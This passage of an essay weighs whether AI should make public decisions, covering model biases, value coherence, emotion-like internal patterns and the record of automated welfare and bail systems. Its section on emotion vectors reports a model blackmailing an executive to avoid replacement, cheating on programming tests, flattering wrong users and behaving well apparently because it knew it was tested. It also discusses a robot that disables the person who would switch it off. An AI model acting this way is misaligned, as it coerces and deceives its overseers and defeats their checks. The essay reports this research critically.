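Other experiments from this period found models doing worse than people. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, used a standard problem about ordering stock. A trader buys an item for 9 francs and sells it for 12, unsold items are worthless, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. An extra item is worth ordering only if it has at least a 75 per cent chance of selling, because 0.75 × 12 = 9, so the trader should order 75. People in an earlier experiment ordered 134 on average, while OpenAI's GPT-4 ordered 175. Always ordering 75 would make about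 114 francs a round on average, always ordering 134 would make about 46, and always ordering 175 would lose about 84.

When the item cost only 3 francs, the best order rose to 225. People raised their average order by 43, to 177, but GPT-4 raised its order by only 7, to 182. GPT-4's orders stayed near the middle of the range and barely changed with the cost. Liu and colleagues found that the models' biases persisted even when the instructions included the formula for the best order.

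*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models' answers to moral dilemmas with people's. The models' answers favoured inaction more strongly than people's did. Most models were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. If a government relied on that advice, whoever drafted the questions would have considerable power.

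### Choices by models from 2026

All these models are now obsolete, but the problem has not disappeared in newer ones. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models read a sentence about the circumstances of a purchase, then chose between standard and premium versions of a hundred products, such as chef's knives. Calling the purchase a treat instead of an ordinary one raised the rate of premium choices by 248 per cent.

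That is not clearly irrational, because a shopper who mentions a treat may be asking for something nicer. The effect of payment method is harder to justify. The shopper kept any unspent money whether paying with a gift card or from a bank account, yet the gift card raised premium choices by 36 per cent. GPT and Gemini were on average more sensitive to such cues than a much smaller model, and letting models reason before answering did not reliably help. Still, every model whose preferences the team could measure favoured lower prices and higher quality.

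Sun and colleagues did not give people the same questions, so their experiment cannot show whether models or people are swayed more. A review by Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, cites evidence that models are more susceptible than people to nudges (small changes in how options are presented). Overall, it places models between human bias and economic rationality.

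Models do better when only the wording changes. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave matching answers to differently worded versions of a question about 85 per cent of the time, one model about 90 per cent, and the other eight models 100 per cent. When a personality questionnaire repeated an item word for word, people gave the same answer about 73 per cent of the time. Seven models were more consistent than that, one of them reaching 99 per cent, but another model scored only 54 per cent. It is useful for an official to treat identical cases identically, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and one that ignores a change of wording may still respond to an irrelevant detail about a gift card.

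### Whether models have coherent values

A ruler's preferences about wars, recessions and lives matter more than its preferences about knives. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 descriptions of possible states of the world and asked which they preferred. They looked for circular preferences, like those of Omohundro's driver among Memphis, New York and Chicago. Comparing three outcomes in pairs can produce eight sets of answers, two of them circular, so a model that chose at random would give circular answers a quarter of the time. The largest models gave them less than 1 per cent of the time.

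Larger models also followed expected utility more closely when choosing between lotteries. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models picked the option they had ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, objected that one can fit a utility function to almost any fixed list of choices. They asked whether the preferences carried over to new cases. For example, a model that prefers a mild recession to some other misfortune should also prefer an even milder recession to that misfortune.

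Their test works as follows:

1. Take a statement from Mazeika and colleagues' list and find the feature that makes it better or worse, such as the depth of a recession.
2. Write three worse versions and three better ones, which makes a ladder of seven steps with the original in the middle.
3. Compare each step with the same outside statement twenty times, swapping the order of the two options in half the trials, and record how often the model chooses the step.
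4. Check whether that rate ever falls as the steps improve. A single fall means that the curve fails.

For instance, a curve with rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 per cent passes. It would fail if the fifth rate were 48, because the model would have chosen a better version less often than a worse one. With 100 ladders and 30 outside statements, each model produced 3,000 curves. GPT-5.4 kept the right order in 41.3 per cent of them without reasoning and 58.6 per cent with it. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did best, at 80.1 per cent with reasoning.

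GPT-5.4 understood the ladders. When it compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it picked the better one at least 99 per cent of the time. Larger models were not always more coherent, since GPT-5.4-Mini scored higher than the full model both with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered GLM-4.5-Hybrid's score from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

Most curves rose, but one changed answer in twenty can make a curve fail even if it otherwise rises steadily. A completely flat curve passes because it never falls. Opus 4.6's curves were notably flat, with a statistically clear trend in only 58 per cent of cases, the lowest share of any model. Part of its lead may therefore come from not responding to the steps. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, although people and another model checked them. Without human scores for comparison, nobody can say whether a typical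 voter or minister would do better.

The two studies are compatible because models can rank a fixed list of outcomes with hardly any circular preferences and still make local mistakes when someone varies an outcome by degrees. Average scores were lowest on religion and personal freedom, where Ajayi and colleagues suspect that the training text reflects real human disagreement. This is weak evidence, since the study had only one ladder on religion and three on freedom.

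Ajayi and colleagues treat coherence as a condition of trust, since people cannot predict an agent whose values do not fit together. But a coherent agent can still have bad values. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from many choices made by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, that it would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The exact rate deserves little confidence, because it comes from curves fitted to forced choices, and the preferences a model reports may differ from the goals it would pursue. But if a ruler did hold such values, greater coherence would only lead it to apply them more consistently.

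### Reliability and knowing when not to answer

AI has helped mathematicians make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but leading models still make mistakes that a child would avoid. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to count how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

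The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Much of that drop is to be expected, because if errors are independent, a model that is right 97 per cent of the time will get four answers in a row right only 0.97<sup>4</sup>, or about 89 per cent, of the time. Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so these are not error rates for everyday work. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. Visual errors matter less for a system that reads benefit claims than for one that inspects buildings.

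Mistakes do less damage if a system recognises when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests this with 6,000 factual questions in six fields, and penalises wrong answers but not refusals to answer. Its index runs from −100 to 100, and equal numbers of right and wrong answers score 0. The firm also reports how often a model that fails to answer correctly has guessed wrongly instead of declining. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of the models tested, 67 per cent, and an index score of 43. If the index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model got about 24 per cent wrong and declined only about 9 per cent. It would then have guessed on nearly three-quarters of the questions it failed to answer correctly.

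Guessing can be rational. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point and no answer scores zero, a system should answer whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, as might be true of wrongly stopping someone's housing benefit, the system should answer only when it is more than 90 per cent sure. A rational official would change this threshold with the stakes, and a single guessing rate does not show whether a model does this.

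A low rate does not imply much knowledge either. A very small model had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' ranking, 1 per cent, and a system that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The index measures both knowledge and restraint. When the test was new, the best model scored 13 and only four of 40 scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 44. These figures compare models with one another and not with people, who are often overconfident too.

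### What a rationality score leaves out

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assembled tests from psychology, economics, game theory and other fields, and found a high overall level of rationality in models that are now old. That overall result is an imperfect measure because some of the tests are questionnaires in which people describe themselves, for example how well they manage their emotions or how much they enjoy thinking. A model's description of itself is weak evidence of how it decides.

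Other parts of the score depend on a debatable view of what rational agents want. In a public goods game, each player can keep tokens or put them into a common fund that benefits everyone. When the game is played once, Zhou and colleagues count keeping more tokens as more rational, because a player who cares only about personal winnings does best that way. Elsewhere in the benchmark, groups of models score higher when they cooperate to get good results for all. Each rule makes sense within its own field, but a citizen might prefer a ruler who scored badly on the public goods game. Two models with equal scores could govern very differently, as could the two planners who agreed on every forecast.

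Scores for individual models also don't measure what happens when one model makes everyone's decisions. If one benefits officer in ten misreads a rule, the others will decide similar claims differently, and someone may notice the discrepancy. But a single model that misreads the rule may give every claimant the same wrong answer, and that consistency will make the mistake harder to notice.

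## Whether a machine without strong emotions would be safer

Supporters of delegation also believe that weaker emotions make machines more reliable and less dangerous than people. Anger, fear and loyalty spoil some public decisions. But an agent can seek power without being driven by emotion, and some emotions seem to keep people from doing harm. It is also doubtful that today's AI systems are unemotional in the relevant sense, since researchers have found patterns inside a language model that change its behaviour much as desperation or calm would change a person's.

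### How emotion distorts public decisions

Pellissier (2015), in *Should Politicians be Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, makes an enthusiastic case for machines without strong emotions. He blames vanity for Julius Caesar's dictatorship and for the 1,100-room palace of Turkey's President Erdoğan. He blames revenge for Genghis Khan's destruction of Central Asia and, in part, for the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. He says an AI system has no clan or religion to avenge. He picked these examples to suit his case, and historians would add other causes for most of them.

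Studies that compare many decisions provide better evidence. The economists Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan found that juvenile court judges in Louisiana gave longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. The effect came from judges who had studied at that university. In late 2001, after the September attacks, the psychologist Jennifer Lerner and her colleagues studied nearly a thousand Americans, prompting some to feel fear and others to feel anger. The frightened group thought further attacks were more likely than the angry group did.

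A machine that doesn't support a football team would not make the judges' mistake, which counts in its favour, but it could still make others. Without any prompting meant to provoke anger, GPT-4 ordered far too much stock, and newer models chose more expensive products when the shopper had a gift card.

### No evolved drive to dominate

Supporters can also argue that a machine would not want power the way ambitious people do. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that intelligence only supplies the means to a goal. They argue that natural selection produced the instinct to survive and dominate, and that AI systems did not have to evolve. They point out that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance.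 They conclude that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

Pinker (2015), a psychologist, complains in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In *We’re told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his later book *Enlightenment Now*, he compares the fear of clever machines to a fear that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle.

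This is a good answer to anyone who expects a clever machine to crave power as Caesar did, but not to Omohundro, whose chess robot would resist being unplugged even if it had no ambition. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point to LeCun in a public exchange after the 2019 article. His example was a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee and can press a button to disable the one person who might switch it off.

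LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would leave out safeguards. Suppose the safeguard is a penalty for disabling someone, the coffee is worth 1, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the person will switch the robot off. Disabling the person then raises the robot's expected reward by 0.01, so a penalty of 0.02 is enough to prevent it. If the chance rises to 5 per cent, the robot gains 0.05 and the same penalty is too small. The robot has no drive to dominate in either case, and its safety depends on whether the penalty exceeds the gain.

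Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* defends LeCun's side by arguing that designers can limit an AI's goals. A chess program never resists being unplugged just before checkmate, because its goal does not extend beyond the game. Designers could tell an AI system to pursue a goal only while it is running, and always subject to further instructions. These limits might work well for a system that processes benefit claims. They are less suited to a machine that governs, because its supporters often want it to keep to long-term plans when impatient people would rather drop them.

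LeCun and Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, would both make AI safer by adding something like an emotion. LeCun does not rely on AI lacking bad drives. In a 2025 post, which appears in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*, he called for engineers to hardwire submission to humans and empathy into AI systems, as the equivalent of an animal's instincts. He is confident that humans will stay in charge, and says in LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, that even when AI systems are better researchers than we are, "we will still be their boss". Hinton is much more worried. He expects superintelligent AI to want to survive and gain control, and Fortune (2025) reports his proposal to give it a "maternal instinct" so that it treats weaker humans with sympathy.

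### What emotion contributes to judgement

One reason to give a machine something like emotion is that any decision-maker has limited time and attention. *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) treats the mind as a processor that works on one thing at a time but has to serve many needs in an unpredictable world. Such a processor needs a way to finish or abandon a goal, so that no single goal takes over, and a way to interrupt itself when something urgent happens. Simon observed that the interrupting mechanism has the properties people usually attribute to emotion.

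If a dam begins to fail while a minister is revising a pensions bill, fear makes her drop the bill, even though continuing would be an efficient way to pursue the goal she already has. An alarm could make a machine switch tasks in the same way without anyone feeling fear, but somebody would have to decide what sets it off. A threshold set too low would interrupt the machine's work over minor problems, and one set too high would let the valley flood before the machine responded.

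Mark Waser, an AI developer whom Pellissier interviewed, gave a similar reason for expecting AI systems to have emotions or something very close to them. A machine cannot recalculate everything in an emergency, so it will fall back on trained rules of thumb, triggered by states that resemble fear or caution. Waser liked the idea of AI leaders and hoped they could switch off unsuitable drives while in office, but he warned that they would lack the moral sense that evolution has given people.

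The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued that people reason badly about their own lives when emotion is missing. His best-known patient, whom he called Elliot, had lost part of the front of his brain to a tumour and the operation to remove it. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he spent hours on trivial choices, lost his job and went bankrupt, and he described all this without distress. Damasio suggested that experience normally attaches bodily feelings to options, so that a bad one feels wrong before the person has worked out why. He called these feelings somatic markers.

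In 1994, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues published a test of the idea, now known as the Iowa gambling task. Players receive 2,000 dollars in play money and turn over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, and some also carry a loss. Nobody tells the players how the decks differ.

| Deck | Gain on each card | Losses in every ten cards | Result over ten cards |
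|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Five losses, 1,250 in total | −250 |
| B | 100 | One loss of 1,250 | −250 |
| C | 50 | Five losses, 250 in total | +250 |
| D | 50 | One loss of 250 | +250 |

Healthy players tried all the decks and gradually moved to C and D, while patients with damage like Elliot's kept returning to A and B. In a later version, ten healthy players began to sweat slightly before they reached for a bad deck, and to avoid those decks before they could explain why. Six patients did not sweat beforehand, and three of them still chose from the bad decks after eventually working out which ones were bad.

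Later experiments weakened the case for somatic markers. Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more carefully in 2004 and found that those who chose well usually did know which decks were better, so unconscious feelings may not have been guiding them. A year later Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out that the bad decks look best at first, because their large losses come only after several cards. Players must therefore unlearn an early preference. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so the losses came sooner, patients with this kind of damage did as well as healthy people. Their difficulty may have been changing course, rather than a general lack of feeling about risk.

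A lack of emotion was an advantage in another game. Baba Shiv and colleagues, including Bechara and Damasio, gave players 20 chances to keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss that paid 2.50 dollars or nothing. A bet is worth 1.25 dollars on average, so a player who wants the most money should always bet. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet in about 84 per cent of rounds, and healthy players in about 58 per cent, partly because losing made the healthy players cautious. Players in the Iowa task can learn about the deck from a loss, but losing a coin toss doesn't help them predict the next one. Emotional reactions to losses therefore helped people in the Iowa task but cost them money in the coin game. A government faces both kinds of loss and often doesn't know which kind it has suffered.

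Researchers have since given the Iowa task to language models. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) found that inducing anger made some models, in some settings, less sensitive to the penalties for bad choices.

### Guilt, sympathy and hesitation in people with power

Nobody can run experiments on heads of government, so the evidence that emotion restrains the powerful comes mostly from history. It often concerns the people who carry out orders, whom every ruler depends on. Christopher Browning's book *Ordinary Men* describes a German police battalion of about 500 men whose superiors ordered them to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland, in July 1942. The commander, visibly distressed, let men who did not feel up to the task step aside. About a dozen did so at once, and Browning estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of those assigned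 to shoot eventually avoided it.

Most of the men went on killing, so horror and pity did little to restrain them. Their superiors still had to take the men's distress into account, and later gave much of the shooting to other units and used the battalion more for clearing ghettos and loading trains to the death camps. A regime with machines that obeyed without distress would not have had even that difficulty.

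Hesitation can matter too. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later spoke of a gut feeling, but he also had reasons, including that a real attack would probably involve many more missiles. People remember the case because he was right, but an officer with the same feeling during a real attack would have been disastrously wrong.

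Sympathy can also make decisions unfair, because it favours whoever has our attention. The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues told students about a gravely ill girl and let them move her up a waiting list, ahead of children with a stronger claim. About three-quarters of those who had tried to imagine her feelings moved her up, compared with a third of those who had tried to stay objective. A machine without sympathy could run that list more fairly.

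Engineers could try to keep the restraint that emotion provides without the favouritism, for instance by making a system stop and consult a person before it does anything irreversible. This would partly replace hesitation, but they would have to define "irreversible" in advance, whereas the men at Józefów recognised without a rule that something was terribly wrong.

### Emotion-like patterns inside a language model

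A language model may not be the unemotional machine assumed so far. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. Representing a customer's anger helps a model predict what the customer will write next. Developers later train the model to play a helpful assistant, but they cannot specify its behaviour in every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with human patterns of behaviour. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

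The team looked for these patterns as follows:

1. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "brooding" and "desperate". For each word the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, without using the word itself.
2. They fed the stories back into the model, recorded its internal activity as long lists of numbers, and averaged the activity for each emotion.
3. They subtracted the average for all the emotions, which left what was distinctive about each one. They then removed patterns that also showed up in emotionally neutral text.

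The result for each word was an "emotion vector", a pattern whose strength the team could measure as the model worked. The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned taking a painkiller, and the team changed only the dose. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weakened.

The team tested whether the patterns affect behaviour by steering the model, which means adding a pattern to its internal activity or subtracting one. They first tested the effect on the model's preferences among 64 activities, which they scored with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, the model would then choose that activity 77 per cent of the time over one it had previously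 rated equally.

The team then tested an early, unreleased snapshot of the model on a scenario from earlier safety research. The model plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair.

| Change to the model's internal activity | Runs in which it blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|
| No change | 22% |
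| "Desperate" strengthened | 72% |
| "Desperate" weakened | 0% |
| "Calm" strengthened | 0% |
| "Calm" weakened | 66% |

These figures partly support the claim that calmer machines are safer, but other results from the same scenario count against removing emotion altogether. Weakening the "nervous" pattern made blackmail more common, and the model then expressed few moral reservations. In one run it described its use of leverage as "strategic excellence". Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail rarer, so the harm did not come from negative emotions in general. Strengthening anger moderately raised the blackmail rate, but when anger was strengthened much further, the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

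The team also set the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allows. The numbers in the test lists happened to be evenly spaced, so a formula would give the right total. When the team strengthened "desperate", the model wrote a program that checked ten numbers, assumed that the rest followed the same pattern and applied the formula. The program passed the tests but would silently give wrong totals for many other lists. Across seven such tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 per cent with "desperate" strongly weakened to about 70 per cent with it strongly strengthened.

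Weakening "calm" also led the model to cheat, but its reasoning then contained outbursts in capital letters that would alert anyone reading it. Strengthening "desperate" could lead the model to cheat with no visible sign of emotion. In the list-adding example, its reasoning was orderly throughout, so a supervisor who judged the model by its tone would have had no cause for concern.

More calm isn't always better, either. Strengthening "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to agree with users who were wrong, which would make it a bad adviser to a head of government. Weakening them made it harsher. When one user believed his paintings foretold disasters, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence, but with "loving" strengthened it called his ability "a profound gift".

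Steering can push a pattern well beyond its usual strength, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. But some evidence came from unsteered runs. The "desperate" pattern was stronger in versions of the blackmail scenario that led to more blackmail, and in one programming run it rose with each failed test and fell once the cheat had worked. The later version of the model never blackmailed anyone in the blackmail scenario, but Sofroniew and colleagues attribute that to its awareness of being tested, so the result is not very reassuring.

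Human Progress dismisses blackmail in such tests as role-play because the scenario is full of clues pointing to blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues agree that the patterns come from machinery for modelling characters, but they argue that the assistant is itself a character, so whatever influences the character also affects its work. For someone deciding how much power to delegate, the cause of the behaviour may matter less than the behaviour itself. Even Human Progress would not give today's agents unrestricted access to a person's email and bank account.

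The team calls these patterns functional emotions because they influence behaviour as emotions would, but the findings don't show whether the model feels anything. Human emotions can last, as when a politician holds a grudge for years, but these patterns mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, including the emotions of users and fictional characters.

Other experiments suggest that models besides Claude show these effects. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* that particular emotions could improve both a model's abilities and its safety, though strengthening an emotion did not always strengthen its effect. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports that emotional steering shifts the threshold at which an image-interpreting model judges something to be a hazard. This is close to the role that Simon gave emotion, and it raises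 the same problem of where to set the threshold.

Anthropic warns that training a model never to express distress could leave the underlying patterns in place and teach the model to hide them. It suggests watching the patterns directly for early signs of trouble, which Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary from a Stanford neuroscience group, calls a kind of psychiatric monitoring. Such checks would be more useful than a model's composed manner, which is weak evidence that the patterns behind it are calm if the model can write just as evenly while a "desperate" pattern pushes it to cheat. Engineers would still have to be careful about which patterns they removed, because nervousness, which looks like a flaw in a ruler, helped hold the model back in the blackmail scenario.

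## What the record of automated decisions shows

For decades, courts, doctors, companies and welfare agencies have used formulas and software to make or guide decisions. Their experience tests the claim that a more rational ruler would make better decisions for the people it rules. Statistical rules usually predict better than experts when people agree on what to predict and can check the result later. The record is much worse where officials gave software a bad rule and then ignored the people it harmed.

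### Statistical rules against expert judgement

The psychologist Paul Meehl began the modern debate in 1954 with his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared the predictions of experts, who weighed the facts about a person in their heads, with predictions a clerk could make by putting the facts into a formula that gave each one a fixed weight. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly he counted, on matters such as parole, psychiatric treatment and college grades. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

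In one of these studies, Theodore Sarbin compared a formula with counsellors at the University of Minnesota, who interviewed new students and read their files before predicting their grades. The formula used only a student's rank at school and aptitude test score. It predicted men's grades better than the counsellors did, and women's grades about equally well.

In 2000, William Grove and four colleagues pooled 136 studies comparing the accuracy of formulas and experts. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the method of counting, they clearly beat the experts in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and clearly lost in 6 to 16 per cent, and the rest were close to ties. Experience did not close the gap, and the experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person.

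Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using a personality test, and fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements. The formulas generally diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinicians they imitated. They used no information that the clinicians lacked, but they weighted the test scores the same way for every patient.

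Meehl also described when an expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula correctly gives a man a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema on a certain night, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg. The forecast is now clearly wrong. But experts make exceptions too often, and most of those exceptions turn out to be mistakes.

### Bail, and what happens when judges can overrule the algorithm

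The decision whether to jail a defendant before trial depends on a prediction of what the defendant will do if released. In New York, the law told judges to consider the risk that a defendant would not come back to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand New York City cases, using each defendant's age, charge and criminal record but not race.

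They faced an awkward gap in the data, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. They first assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. As a check, they used the fact that some judges are much stricter than others although they see similar defendants:

1. Take the people whom the lenient judges released, whose later behaviour is on record.
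2. Let the algorithm jail the riskiest of them until it has jailed as many people as a stricter judge would.
3. Compare the rate of missed hearings among those who remain with the rate among the people whom the stricter judge released.

In the team's simulation, the algorithm could cut missed hearings by about 25 per cent while jailing the same number of people as the judges did, or jail about 42 per cent fewer people with no rise in missed hearings. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released then failed to appear.

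These are large gains, but the algorithm cannot determine which one to pursue. Like the two planners, people who care most about orderly courts would choose differently from people who care most about the liberty of defendants not yet convicted.

The simulation also assumed that judges would follow the algorithm's recommendations, and in practice they often do not. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consult a risk score. Megan Stevenson examined more than a million cases there and found only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and crime before trial did not fall. Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the recommended leniency for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores.

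In 2023, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang tested whether such exceptions improve decisions. In the American court system they studied, 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of them chose exceptions that were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. So some judges can recognise when a case calls for an exception, and a rule that banned all exceptions would prevent them from using that knowledge.

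A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had less favorable results. Researchers randomly chose whether the judge would see a defendant's risk score. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the score did not significantly improve decisions about cash bail, and that following it automatically would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made. The score was a simple points system, much cruder than the New York algorithm, so both findings can be right, and a court still has to test the particular tool it means to use.

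### Diagnosis and driving

Recent systems can gather facts as well as weigh them. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests until they reached a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system diagnosed 83 per cent correctly, and physicians with reference materials 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 per cent.

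The hard cases somewhat overstate the machine's advantage, since a generalist would normally send such patients to a specialist. But the emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, and the gap there is still 33 percentage points. The larger limitation is that simulated patients do not forget symptoms, refuse tests or get worse while waiting. The results are still strong evidence about judgement, and a health service that ignored them would leave many patients with the wrong diagnosis.

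Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo chose the comparison and chooses where its cars drive, but errors in the comparison would have to be enormous to erase a difference of that size.

California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. According to a Fortune report that month, several had driven into a section closed for construction, and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

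A fleet of self-driving cars can be much safer than human drivers on average and still fail in a situation that almost any human driver would understand. Because the cars run the same software, a road layout that causes one to fail may cause many to fail. Shared software also allows one correction to reach every car, an advantage human drivers lack.

### Robodebt

Mistakes in welfare decisions are harder to notice than car crashes. Under a scheme popularly known as Robodebt, piloted in 2015, the Australian government demanded money back from people who had received benefits.

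By law, each person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight. The tax office had only the total that employers had paid them over a longer period, usually a year. The scheme's software compared the two figures and, where they differed, sent the person a letter asking for an explanation. If the person did not reply or could not produce old payslips, the software spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

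An invented example shows what went wrong. A woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. For the other thirteen fortnights she claims benefit and truthfully reports no earnings. The software averages her annual income of 26,000 dollars over the whole year, which gives 1,000 dollars a fortnight. It therefore treats her as having failed to report 13,000 dollars while she was on benefit.

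Before Robodebt, benefit staff sometimes used averaging, but they usually asked employers for the real figures. Robodebt made recipients prove they had no debt, and it removed most of the staff time that had kept the number of cases low. The government went from starting about 20,000 of these reviews a year to starting about 20,000 a week at the scheme's peak.

When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. It had collected about 751 million from 381,000 of them.

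The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the main public inquiry, traced how this went on for more than four years. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging would not be lawful unless legislation changed. Cabinet approved the scheme, which promised large savings, without hearing of that advice. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled against averaged debts, but its first-level decisions were private, and the department neither appealed nor changed its practice. In 2018, an outside law firm told the department that the method was unlawful, but officials left the advice in draft.

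Victoria Legal Aid finally forced the government to respond by taking cases to the Federal Court, where a loss would be public. One of its clients, Deanna Amato, had lost her tax refund to a debt she did not owe. The government stopped relying on averaging in November 2019 and about a week later conceded in court that her debt was unlawful.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive help with childcare costs in advance and must later show that they were entitled to it. From 2013 the tax administration used a model trained on earlier cases to score applications for risk. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, and people still made the decisions in this part of the process.

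The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that the model's use of nationality as a risk indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official who received a flagged file was not told why the model had flagged it. An official who doesn't know the reason for a flag can easily assume it was justified, and will find it hard to correct if it was wrong.

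The worst harm came from what officials did next. They read the law as all or nothing, so a family could lose its benefit for the whole year over a missing signature or a small unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. Many families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. If officials also decided that the parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, the family could not get an ordinary repayment plan. Some cases began without the model, when fraud teams stopped payments to whole groups of families because they suspected the families' childcare agency.

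The government first estimated that about 26,000 parents had suffered, and it later recognised more than 40,000 as victims. In its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice", 2020), a parliamentary committee of inquiry blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, had upheld the all-or-nothing reading for years, so families who appealed lost. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, an internal legal adviser, wrote a memo saying that the administration had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors set it aside.

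Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, kept pressing their cases. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws uncovered the facts over several years. The Council of State abandoned its earlier interpretation of the law in October 2019, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

### England's exam grades in 2020

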